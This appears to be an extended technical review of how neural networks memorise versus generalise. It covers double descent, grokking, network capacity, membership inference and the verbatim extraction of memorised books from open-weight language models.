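Neither account guarantees good predictions. Infinite Faculty notes that simpler functions sometimes generalise worse, and that researchers sometimes disagree about which function is simpler. A preference for the smallest norm can also be misplaced. In the regression formula, with equally important features and g = 10, it discards 90 per cent of the signal even when there is no noise.

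### Why rare cases may require memorisation

A simple rule can also fail on exceptions, so a network that has learned what birds usually look like may still need to memorise a penguin. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that such cases are common enough that a network must memorise them to reach the best accuracy. In this sense, a network memorises an example's label if it predicts the label after training on that example but probably would not if the example were left out.

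The argument depends on data having a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are individually rare but collectively common. Suppose there are 5,000 rare kinds of picture, each making up one in 50,000 of all pictures, so that together they make up 10 per cent. In a training set of 50,000 pictures, about 37 per cent of these kinds will appear exactly once, and those kinds will account for about 3.7 per cent of future pictures. If the general rule gets them wrong, a network that never memorises single examples will lose up to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy.

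*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, explains that a lone mislabelled picture and a lone picture of a real but rare kind are statistically indistinguishable during training, so the network has to store both or neither. Storing both helps if enough of the odd examples are real, and does harm if most are errors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting experiments on images and text, but adds that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

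Memorising rare features separately may also help a network handle new combinations of them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument to these combinations.

On this account, spare capacity is useful because the network needs room to store rare cases even after it has learned every general rule. If so, preventing all memorisation, for example to protect privacy, could reduce accuracy, particularly on rare cases.

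### Does double descent depend on how parameters are counted?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that some double descent curves combine two kinds of growth on one axis. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent in decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves. Belkin's group first added leaves to a single tree and, once it could grow no further, added parameters by averaging more and more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment, varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, and found no double descent in either case. They could move or remove the peak by changing the point at which they switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

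The switch is less obvious in linear regression. Below the threshold, where there are fewer features than the n training examples, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit. Above it, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to compressing all the features into n combinations and fitting one coefficient to each. Adding features then improves the combinations without adding coefficients to fit.

Curth and colleagues propose counting effective parameters. In the methods they studied, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. To find the effective number of parameters, they sum the squared weights for each new input, average those sums across inputs, and multiply by the number of training examples. For example, a method that averages the labels of the five nearest examples out of 10,000 has 10,000/5 = 2,000 effective parameters. When they plotted test error against this number,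 the double descent curves became ordinary U shapes.

This is a convincing account of trees and linear regression, but Curth and colleagues limit their claim to methods other than deep learning. Nakkiran and colleagues changed only the width of their networks, with no obvious switch, although regression shows that a switch can be hidden. They also found double descent during training, when the number of parameters does not change. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains this form of double descent by separating how quickly a network learns its internal representation from how quickly it learns to read answers from it.

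Other replies accept much of the objection. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that double descent was known three decades before it became famous and also occurs in linear models, so it requires no special theory of neural networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions the practical importance of double descent, because studies of how language models improve with size generally show no peak. Morris and colleagues did find one in small language models, at the point where the data began to exceed the model's capacity. The objection changes what can be inferred about complexity from the curve, but adding parameters to a model near its threshold can still make it worse.

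### Measuring complexity by norm or compressed length

If the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity, one alternative is the norm of the weights. In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed linear regression and random-feature models, which can represent non-linear functions. Double descent disappeared when they plotted error against the norm. Error followed the usual U-shaped curve below the interpolation threshold and rose with the norm above it.

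They also report that when two models on opposite sides of the threshold have the same norm, the overparameterised one predicts better. Their experiments with random features support this, but it is not true of every model. In the regression example with noise, the squared norm is 1.25 both at g = 0.5, where the error is 0.25, and at about g = 1.45, where the error is 0.87. The norm alone therefore does not determine how well a model generalises, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it is the best measure.

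Compressed length applies to deep networks more directly. Gan and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Zakerinia and colleagues, which bounds the gap between training error and true error for several tasks learned together. With probability at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

L is the length in bits of a joint compressed description of the trained models, and N is the total number of training examples. The number of parameters does not appear.

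This bound can distinguish between Zhang and colleagues' two networks, even though they have the same architecture. Describing a network that reproduces 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits. The bound then exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee, which is correct for a network that can only guess on the test. If the network trained on true labels could be described in 10,000 bits (an invented figure), the bound would be 0.26, or 26 percentage points.

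The bound is tighter when tasks share structure. Suppose ten tasks have 50,000 examples each and need 10,000 bits each, of which 8,000 are common to all ten. Together they need 28,000 bits instead of 100,000, and the bound on their average gap falls to 14 points.

It is still unclear why larger networks should be more compressible. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that, beyond the threshold, larger models reach a similar training error with solutions that may compress further. But Infinite Faculty points to a recent compression study whose bounds are still better for models with fewer parameters, even though larger models generalise better in practice. Compression can therefore explain why a particular trained network generalises, but it does not yet reliably predict how much better a larger one would generalise.

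## When does a network stop storing examples and start learning rules?

The same network can store random labels or learn a pattern that holds for new examples. There are two main accounts of which it does. In the first, a network starts to generalise when it runs out of capacity to store examples. In the second, a network first fits its data by memorising or by learning a rule, whichever is faster. The accounts differ on networks with spare capacity.

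### Running out of capacity

After experimenting on random strings, Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments on real text. They cut pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, into passages of 64 tokens and trained networks of many sizes on training sets of many sizes. Cutting the pages made 1 to 2 per cent of the passages duplicates of others, so they removed duplicates again.

As the training set grew, the number of memorised bits rose towards the network's capacity and then fell. Part of this fall comes from how memorisation was measured. The reference model was the network that predicted the text best, usually a larger one. A small network with a large training set rarely improves on the reference model's predictions, even if it still holds some details of individual passages.

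The test loss got worse as the information in the training set approached the network's capacity, then dropped quickly once the data exceeded it. This is double descent with a growing dataset instead of a growing network. The turning point came at roughly 100,000 passages, depending on the size of the network, which roughly matches the capacity figures. A network of 6.86 million parameters holds about 25 million bits, so 100,000 passages would fill it if each carried 250 bits (an assumed figure).

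Morris and colleagues suggest that once a network can no longer store passages one by one, it has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalisation. The position of the peak fits this explanation well but does not prove it, because a peak would also appear at the same place if fitting the last few passages distorted the network's other predictions, as happens in linear regression.

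They also tested whether the networks could recite their training text, by giving each network the first 32 tokens of a passage and checking whether it produced the rest exactly. Networks with very small training sets completed every passage. The success rate fell as the training set grew, but it levelled off above zero, at almost the same rate as for 10,000 passages that the networks had never seen. So in a large training set without duplicates, nearly all exact completions came from text that the networks could have predicted without training on it.

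There were exceptions. In a network of 20 million parameters trained beyond its capacity, the most memorised passages tended to be those with the rarest words. Of the top twenty, 17 contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the training set was mostly English. The network could recite one Japanese passage in full from its first token. (Morris and colleagues give the size of this training set as both 65,536 and 260,000 passages. Only the larger figure could plausibly fill a network of this size.)

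### Grokking and the critical dataset size

The second account comes from research on grokking, in which a network performs well on unseen examples only long after it has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues discovered this in 2021 in small transformers learning modular arithmetic. In addition modulo 113, for example, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

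*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a typical example. With about 2,000 training pairs, the network fitted all of them within 500 steps but needed about 3,500 steps to answer the unseen pairs correctly. With many more pairs, it could do both after about 500 steps. With 1,500 or fewer, it never got even half of the unseen pairs right.

(Morris and colleagues also use the word "grokking", for the point at which the data exceed a network's capacity. But their networks generalise when they can no longer fit all their data, whereas the networks in these experiments have already fitted everything.)

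Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay before generalisation to competition between two circuits (internal mechanisms that produce answers). One circuit memorises the training pairs and the other computes the rule. The memorising circuit develops faster, but the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Weight decay penalises large parameters, so it gradually strengthens the generalising circuit at the expense of the memorising one.

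The amount of data matters because each new example adds to what the memorising circuit has to store, while a rule covers new examples without storing anything more. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. With more examples, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence. In networks that had learned the rule, the parameter size needed did not depend on the size of the dataset. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Below that size, memorising is more efficient, so training does not favour a switch to the rule.

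This explanation led to two new predictions:

- *Ungrokking*: if a network has learned the rule and continues training on a small enough part of its data, it should go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues found that test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero around a particular dataset size. As predicted, the strength of weight decay did not change that size.
- *Semi-grokking*: near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. This was rare. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly settled at a middling test accuracy, such as 83 per cent.

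Estimates of the critical size vary. Varma and colleagues put it somewhat below 1,500 pairs, or 12 per cent of the total. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, saw no grokking with 25 per cent or less. Training time probably explains much of the difference, because the delay before grokking grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. Varma and colleagues continued some runs for millions of epochs (passes through the training set), and a shorter experiment could miss grokking that would have happened later.

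The boundary appears to be sharp in modular arithmetic. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks of different sizes, adapting a method physicists use to test for phase transitions such as freezing. A sharp boundary fitted the results much better than a gradual change, but the results did not establish what type of transition it was.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. Singh and colleagues reject shrinking parameters as the main cause. They trained a network on arithmetic modulo 107 with only 20 per cent of the pairs, which is normally too few, while also training it to imitate the output probabilities of a second network that had already grokked arithmetic modulo 113. The first network generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while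 its parameters were growing.

This shows that a richer training signal can lower the critical size, so the task alone does not determine it. It is weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, because the imitation itself pushes the network towards the general solution. In Singh and colleagues' ordinary training runs on 30 per cent of the pairs, networks grokked within the 15,000 iterations allowed only with weight decay.

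### Timing memorisation and generalisation

Song and Ye tested whether running out of capacity explains when networks of different sizes generalise. Their task was division modulo a prime number p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the possible pairs for ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten runs at each network size. As the networks grew, they passed through three regimes:

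- *Underfitting*: the smallest networks did badly on both training and test pairs.
- *Immediate generalisation*: somewhat larger networks reached high accuracy on the test pairs no later than on the training pairs.
- *Grokking*: still larger networks fitted the training pairs first and generalised later.

The first account does not predict the middle regime. With p = 107, the training labels carry about 38,000 bits. A network of 137,000 parameters can hold about 107,000 bits, at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured for their networks. This network had nearly three times the capacity needed to memorise the labels, yet it generalised without delay in at least one of the ten runs.

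To explain this, Song and Ye measured two times separately. The generalisation time is the number of epochs a network takes to reach 99 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs. The memorisation time is the number it takes to fit an equally large set of random labels. The memorisation time depended almost entirely on the capacity fraction f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

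f = data bits ÷ (0.785 × parameters)

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f) epochs

At f = 0.1, memorising takes about 37 epochs. At f = 0.4 it takes about 1,000, and each further increase of 0.06 doubles the time. A larger network memorises the same data faster because the data fill a smaller part of it.

The formula covers f from 0.02 to 0.51 and probably underestimates the epochs needed at the upper end, because Song and Ye left out the 1,076 runs, out of 4,400, that did not finish within 5,000 epochs. When they allowed 30,000 epochs, two runs at f = 0.49 took 10,416 and 11,724, about four times the formula's prediction. At f = 0.56 and f = 0.60, none of the runs finished. So these networks could not memorise a dataset that would fill little more than half of their measured capacity, at least in any practical amount of time.

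The generalisation time also falls as networks grow, but less steeply. Doubling the parameter count cuts it by slightly more than half. For p = 113, Song and Ye's fitted curves predict that a network of 150,000 parameters will take about 170 epochs to generalise and 880 to memorise, so it should learn the rule first. At 250,000 parameters, both take between 90 and 100 epochs. Beyond that size, memorisation is faster and grokking should begin. For this comparison, Song and Ye used a steeper memorisation curve, fitted only to the runs with f above 0.22.

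The size at which the two times are equal tracks the start of grokking. Ranking the ten primes by this size gives almost exactly the right order, but the size is typically about 48 per cent too high. This result is less impressive than a true forecast, because Song and Ye took the generalisation time and the grokking delay from the same test results.

There are also two problems with how they measured the delay. First, many of the delays were very short. For p = 107, the shortest delay for the smallest network that grokked in all ten of its runs was one epoch, compared with thousands of steps in the usual examples of grokking. Second, they measured training accuracy with dropout on but test accuracy with dropout off. On random labels, turning dropout off for the measurement made memorisation look 2 to 14 times faster, so some of the networks that seemed to generalise at once may have memorised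 their training pairs first.

### A limit on grokking

The fitted curves also predict that grokking will disappear for large primes. The number of training pairs grows roughly with the square of p, so a network must be much larger to memorise them quickly, but a larger network also learns the rule faster. According to the curves, beyond p = 168 memorisation is not faster than learning the rule at any network size, so there is no size at which every run should grok. This threshold is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 149 to 193.

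Song and Ye checked this at larger primes. They tried 18 network sizes for p = 197 and 19 for p = 199, from about 100,000 to 10 million parameters, and no size produced a delay in all ten runs. They found no consistent grokking at p = 193 either, but they did find it at five combinations of prime and network size beyond the predicted limit, at primes 173, 181 and 191.

The results at 197 and 199 are weaker support than they first appear. At one other network size for p = 197, eight of ten runs had a delay of one or two epochs, and that size was excluded only because the criterion required ten out of ten. When Song and Ye measured both times directly at 197, the curves did cross, at about 12 million parameters. The trend is real, since consistent grokking became rarer as p grew, but the exact limit is extrapolated from fitted curves.

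Song and Ye ran a more convincing check by changing the amount of data. At p = 197, they reduced the training share from half of the pairs to 40 per cent, which makes memorising easier. Consistent grokking returned, starting at about 760,000 parameters. With 25 per cent of the pairs, it started at about 107,000 parameters.

### Can both accounts be right?

The conflict is clearest for networks with spare capacity. In Song and Ye's experiments, small networks with enough capacity to memorise generalised at once, and large networks with far more capacity generalised after a delay, so a network does not have to run out of capacity to generalise. But when Morris and colleagues trained networks on text, the main improvement in test loss began only when capacity ran out.

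The steep rise in memorisation time partly resolves the conflict. A network can have half of its capacity free and still need thousands of epochs to memorise its data, so it will first learn any rule that takes only a few hundred. A full network is the extreme case, because it cannot memorise everything however long it trains.

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) observed both routes to generalisation in a single task. They trained one-layer transformers to do modular addition on 3,000 pairs of numbers. A network of width 8 was too small to memorise all the pairs. It memorised some and then, in certain runs, began to improve on training and test pairs together while its parameters grew, which fits Morris and colleagues' explanation. A network of width 64 memorised all the training pairs, then grokked as its parameters shrank,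 which fits Varma and colleagues' explanation.

The same experiments connect grokking with double descent. With 2,600 pairs, networks of width 24 to 40 could memorise the whole training set, but there was too little data for training to favour the rule, and they got almost no test pairs right. Some smaller networks did better because they could not memorise everything. With 4,000 pairs or more, this dip in test accuracy disappeared and larger networks always did better.

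**Task structure** probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. In modular arithmetic, one rule gives every answer, so a network that has learned it gains nothing by storing examples. Text always contains details that no rule predicts, such as names and dates. A network with spare capacity can keep lowering its training loss by storing these details long after it has learned the grammar, which can make its predictions on new text worse.

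Huang and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 addition pairs mixed with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction pairs that had random answers. With the subtraction pairs added, networks had to be about 1,570 times larger to do well on unseen additions. Huang and colleagues argue that the random answers keep the memorising circuit in use, so the network learns the addition rule only when it has plenty of room for both. They ran each setting only three times and reported the best result, so the exact factor is uncertain.

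A network can memorise some examples while it is still learning the rule, even when the rule determines every answer. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in a table of 36 numbers used for comparing DNA sequences, all determined by a fixed rule. They then added four random bits to each answer, which the networks could only memorise. With larger training sets, the networks learned the table before the random bits, even though the table was much longer. When test accuracy first began to rise, training accuracy on the table was roughly the sum of test accuracy and accuracy on the random bits. This suggests that the networks were fitting some examples with the rule and others from memory.

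So and colleagues also found that more data does not always speed up learning. Their networks needed the fewest training steps to learn the table with a medium-sized dataset, and more with larger ones. On three-digit multiplication, extra data helped at first and then made little difference. The researchers suggest that small datasets contain chance regularities that give the network an easier start on some rules. The balance between data and model size can affect how quickly a network learns a rule even when it has more than enough examples.

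**Training length** also affects how much a network memorises. If Morris and colleagues trained on text for as long as on random strings, their networks trained on each of 100,000 passages about 20,000 times, which is ample repetition to fill their capacity. Developers of large language models repeat their data far less. Reflection AI's Beam trained on each unique token fewer than two times on average. With so few repetitions, a model may fail to memorise most passages even if it has the capacity to store them.

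**Regularisation** (measures that discourage memorisation) pushes networks towards learning rules. In one of Song and Ye's comparisons, generalisation time was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so a hundredfold increase in weight decay made networks generalise about ten times faster. Regularisation also lowers measured capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter instead of 0.785, the small networks would have had even more spare capacity, which makes it harder to explain their behaviour by a lack of capacity.

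It is unclear how far the results on arithmetic carry over to language. Zhu and colleagues produced grokking in a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Its test accuracy stayed at the level of guessing and then jumped to about 87 per cent after some 350,000 steps. But they had to start with parameter values ten times larger than usual. The change with dataset size was also more gradual than in arithmetic.

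Larger networks needed more reviews to generalise, whereas in Huang and colleagues' experiments they needed fewer examples, with a network of width 64 needing about 3,000 additions and one of width 32 about 4,000. The unusual starting parameters may be responsible, or larger networks may more easily memorise reviews that have no exact rule behind them. Neither result is a safe guide to how much data a large language model needs.

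Comparing released models cannot settle the question, because under both accounts a model with a thousand times more data than capacity should mostly generalise. A better test would be to train networks on text that fits within their capacity and vary only the number of passes. If capacity alone matters, these networks should do poorly on new text however briefly they train. If speed matters, those that see each passage only a few times should generalise well, even though they have room to store everything.

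## Why can released models recite whole books if most text leaves little trace?

A model whose training data far exceed its capacity should retain little about a typical passage. Researchers can check this with membership inference, which means working out from a model's outputs whether a passage was in its training data. The simplest method uses the loss, which tends to be lower on text the model was trained on. The tester picks a cutoff and classifies every passage with a loss below it as training data.

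### A law for the average passage

Morris and colleagues tried this method on the networks they had trained on 64-token passages of web text. They scored it with F1, a measure that takes account of both missed passages and false alarms. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. The score fell along a smooth curve as the training set grew relative to the network's capacity. Converted to tokens per parameter, t, the curve they fitted is:

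F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 ÷ (1 + e^(0.52t − 1.13)))

(The formula in the paper divides capacity by the size of the dataset, but its constants match the paper's own predictions only if the ratio is the other way up.)

The curve falls from 0.93 at one token per parameter to 0.76 at three and 0.55 at seven. By 20 tokens per parameter, the method is no better than guessing.

To test the law, Morris and colleagues trained two larger networks on datasets for which it predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. A network with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55, and one with about 125 million scored 0.98, 0.66 and 0.53. The largest error was 0.09, but scores clearly declined in both networks. They conclude that the method cannot work for an average passage in current language models, which typically have 100 or more training tokens per parameter. This is an extrapolation, since neither test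 network had more than about seven tokens per parameter, but their scores were already close to guessing at that ratio.

The law covers only the simple loss method. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tried a much more compute-intensive method, which compares the model with many reference models trained for the purpose. It beat guessing on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that a random training passage scores higher than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. A typical passage therefore seems to leave a faint trace.

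### Searching 200 books

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter, so the law predicts that a typical passage would be undetectable. Yet the model can write out almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) searched 200 books for text that models could reproduce. They prompted a model with 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for a book as long as *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This is a demanding standard because it requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each token.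 A book's coverage is the share of its text within at least one extracted continuation.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with publicly available parameters on books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They picked half of their sample at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

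Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and 96 per cent of *Harry Potter*. The table shows coverage at a stricter threshold of 1 per cent and includes *Sandman Slim*, a novel that was memorised much less.

| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
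| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Models of similar size also differed widely in how much they memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 per cent for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 6 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Within the Llama family, newer versions had usually memorised more of a given book than older versions of similar size, even though Meta trained them on more text.

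Cooper and colleagues then used Llama 3.1 70B to generate *Harry Potter* from the beginning. They supplied only "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line, searched for the most probable 50-token continuation, added it to the prompt and repeated. When the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter heading. The output matched the 304-page book almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1, and most differences were in formatting. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

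Chance cannot explain these results. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published after the models' training ended and extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The only passages it could reproduce from one Books3 title were widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

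Exact matching misses a good deal of memorised text. In a follow-up, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations that differed from the original by up to five token edits. This raised the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from the openly documented model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. It also added 76 passages of *The Great Gatsby* for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. Many of the edits were as small as a space beside a dash. Exact matching therefore underestimates memorisation most in the largest models, at least for this book.

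### Why some passages take up capacity and others don't

A novel takes up very little of a large model's capacity. At about 310,000 bits each, 200,000 novels would fill only about a quarter of Llama 3.1 70B's capacity. Lack of space alone therefore cannot explain why the model memorised *Harry Potter* and not *Sandman Slim*, and training must have used the capacity unevenly.

Repetition in the training data is the best-tested reason. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a small proportion of web text appears very many times, while most text has few or no copies. Many sites copy and quote famous speeches and popular books, so a model may train on the same sentences hundreds of times in a single pass through its data.

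Studying released models cannot isolate the effect of repetition, because a much-copied text may also be unusually simple or famous. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random how many times each text appeared. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data, with each text appearing 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed matching documents from the corpus. The inserted text made up at most 0.08 per cent of the tokens, too little to harm the models' general performance.

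Wei and colleagues then tested whether the loss could distinguish inserted texts from similar texts that they had left out. These are the AUC scores for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
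| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This model was trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, well into the range where the law of Morris and colleagues predicts that the method will fail. That prediction was nearly right for texts that appeared once in the training data, but the method was almost perfect for texts that appeared 64 times. The law is compatible with models reciting whole books because Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data, whereas *Harry Potter* appears many times on the web.

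Models also memorised less of a text when the same number of copies appeared in 500 billion training tokens rather than 100 billion. If memorisation depended only on a text's relative frequency, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 1,900 in Llama 3.1's 15 trillion. This estimate is rough at best because Wei and colleagues compared only two corpus sizes, and a 70-billion-parameter model probably needs fewer copies than one with 8 billion.

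Forgetting probably explains part of this effect. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. The model memorised more when they inserted the texts only during the last quarter than when they spread the copies throughout training. Later training seems to overwrite what the model has memorised of a text unless it includes more copies.

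A book's popularity made little difference without extra copies of its text. The 1-billion-parameter model memorised passages from popular and unpopular books equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter model memorised the popular ones only slightly better. This suggests that Llama memorised *Harry Potter* mainly because the text itself is copied and quoted so often, and less because people discuss the book. Such discussion might still help a much larger model more.

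Copies do not have to be exact to help a model memorize a passage. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial 100-token sequences into books and further trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. A single copy gave an AUC of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. With four tokens replaced in each repeat, the AUC was still 0.87, and with 32 replaced it was 0.68. The model evidently combined what the altered versions had in common.

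Such near-copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30 per cent of the duplicated sequences they examined in the Pile, a public training corpus, also had a near-copy with no more than four tokens changed. Developers often remove exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, but this leaves many near-copies. A model may therefore effectively see a text many times even if only one exact copy remains. The size of the effect in full-scale training is less certain, because the experiment used a short second round of training on only 8.7 million tokens.

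Predictable text also takes less capacity to store. If a model can already predict a 50-token passage at 1 bit per token, it needs to store only about 50 more bits to recite it, compared with 125 bits for a passage of the same length at 2.5 bits per token. Models can therefore recite standard legal notices and formulaic prose after memorising relatively little.

### Larger models need fewer copies

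Researchers noticed the effect of model size well before the studies of whole books. Carlini and colleagues (2022) measured how often models completed training passages exactly. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early work as showing that memorisation rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size and of the number of copies of a passage in the training data. Carlini and colleagues also found that longer prompts revealed more memorised text.

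Tirumala and colleagues (2022) tracked memorisation during training and found that larger models memorised faster. According to *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), they also found that models memorise text without the usual signs of overfitting. A model may therefore be memorising text even while its test loss is still improving.

Controlled experiments support these early studies, which compared models on existing text. The Hubble models with 8 billion parameters memorised text more strongly than those with 1 billion at the same number of copies, and memorisation appeared with fewer copies. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports the same difference between models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained on repeated excerpts. These results fit Song and Ye's finding that larger networks memorise the same data in fewer passes.

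However, model size is a poor predictor of how much of a particular book a model can recite. At a threshold of 50 per cent, Pythia 12B had slightly higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* (0.26 per cent) than Llama 3.1 70B (0.12 per cent).

### What extraction shows about the weights

Copyright law is unsettled on whether a model that has memorised a book is a copy of that book, so the exact meaning of these measurements matters. A model can also produce a text by ordinary prediction, without having memorised it.

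*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases by counting a string as memorised only when a model predicts it better than the same model ever could if trained without it. In an artificial language, a model could recite the most frequent strings first, but they were the last to count as memorised. Those strings shared most of their patterns with other strings, so the model could learn to predict them without storing them individually.

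Retraining a released model without each passage is too expensive. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) instead compares training text with similar text written after training ended. When given the start of Wikipedia passages from its training data, OLMo 2 32B produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5 per cent of them. The comparison with newer articles implies that about 1.8 per cent would match without any memorisation, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, so a long exact match is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

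Failure to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model has not memorised it. Coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was only 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. A model may also store only part of the information in a passage. To meet the 0.1 per cent threshold, it can have at most about 10 bits of uncertainty over 50 tokens, whereas typical web text has about 125. Extraction therefore finds passages that the model has stored almost completely, and misses those for which it has stored half of the information.

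Cooper and Swanberg's group tried to detect these partial records by comparing each book with a newer one by the same author. They removed quotations of older text from the newer book, then used the highest probability the model assigned to any remaining passage as the threshold for memorisation. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. A passage at the 10⁻²¹ threshold would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

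The 68.5 per cent figure depends on how well a single newer book represents the model's ability to predict text it has not memorised. Raising the threshold 100,000-fold still left 55.6 per cent above it, so a modest mismatch between the books would not change the result much. For another thriller, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold, even though the book was in the training data.

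## What do stored examples and learned rules look like inside a network?

Extraction shows which passages a model has stored, but not how it stores them. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic studied this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, using networks so small that their internal activations could be plotted in two dimensions. Networks trained on few examples represented each example as its own direction in that space, while those trained on plenty of data used directions to represent features that many examples share.

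### A network with two hidden dimensions

Each example in the experiment is a list of 10,000 numbers, one for each of 10,000 invented features. Each feature is zero with probability 0.999, so a typical example has about ten active features. Henighan's group scaled every example to length 1. The network compresses an example x into two numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

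x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a 2 × 10,000 grid of parameters. The network uses W to compress the input, then uses it again with rows and columns swapped to rebuild the input. The list b holds one adjustable offset per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Since h is two numbers, we can draw it as an arrow in a plane. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than two things in it has to use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up part of what is stored along the others that overlap with it. Interference does little harm if the things seldom occur together, and two training examples never occur together because the network processes them separately.

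Henighan and colleagues trained such networks on sets of T examples, for many values of T. With few examples, the arrows for the examples pointed to the corners of a regular polygon with T corners. The same network's features look randomly scattered when plotted, because each feature's direction is a mixture of the directions of the examples that contain it.

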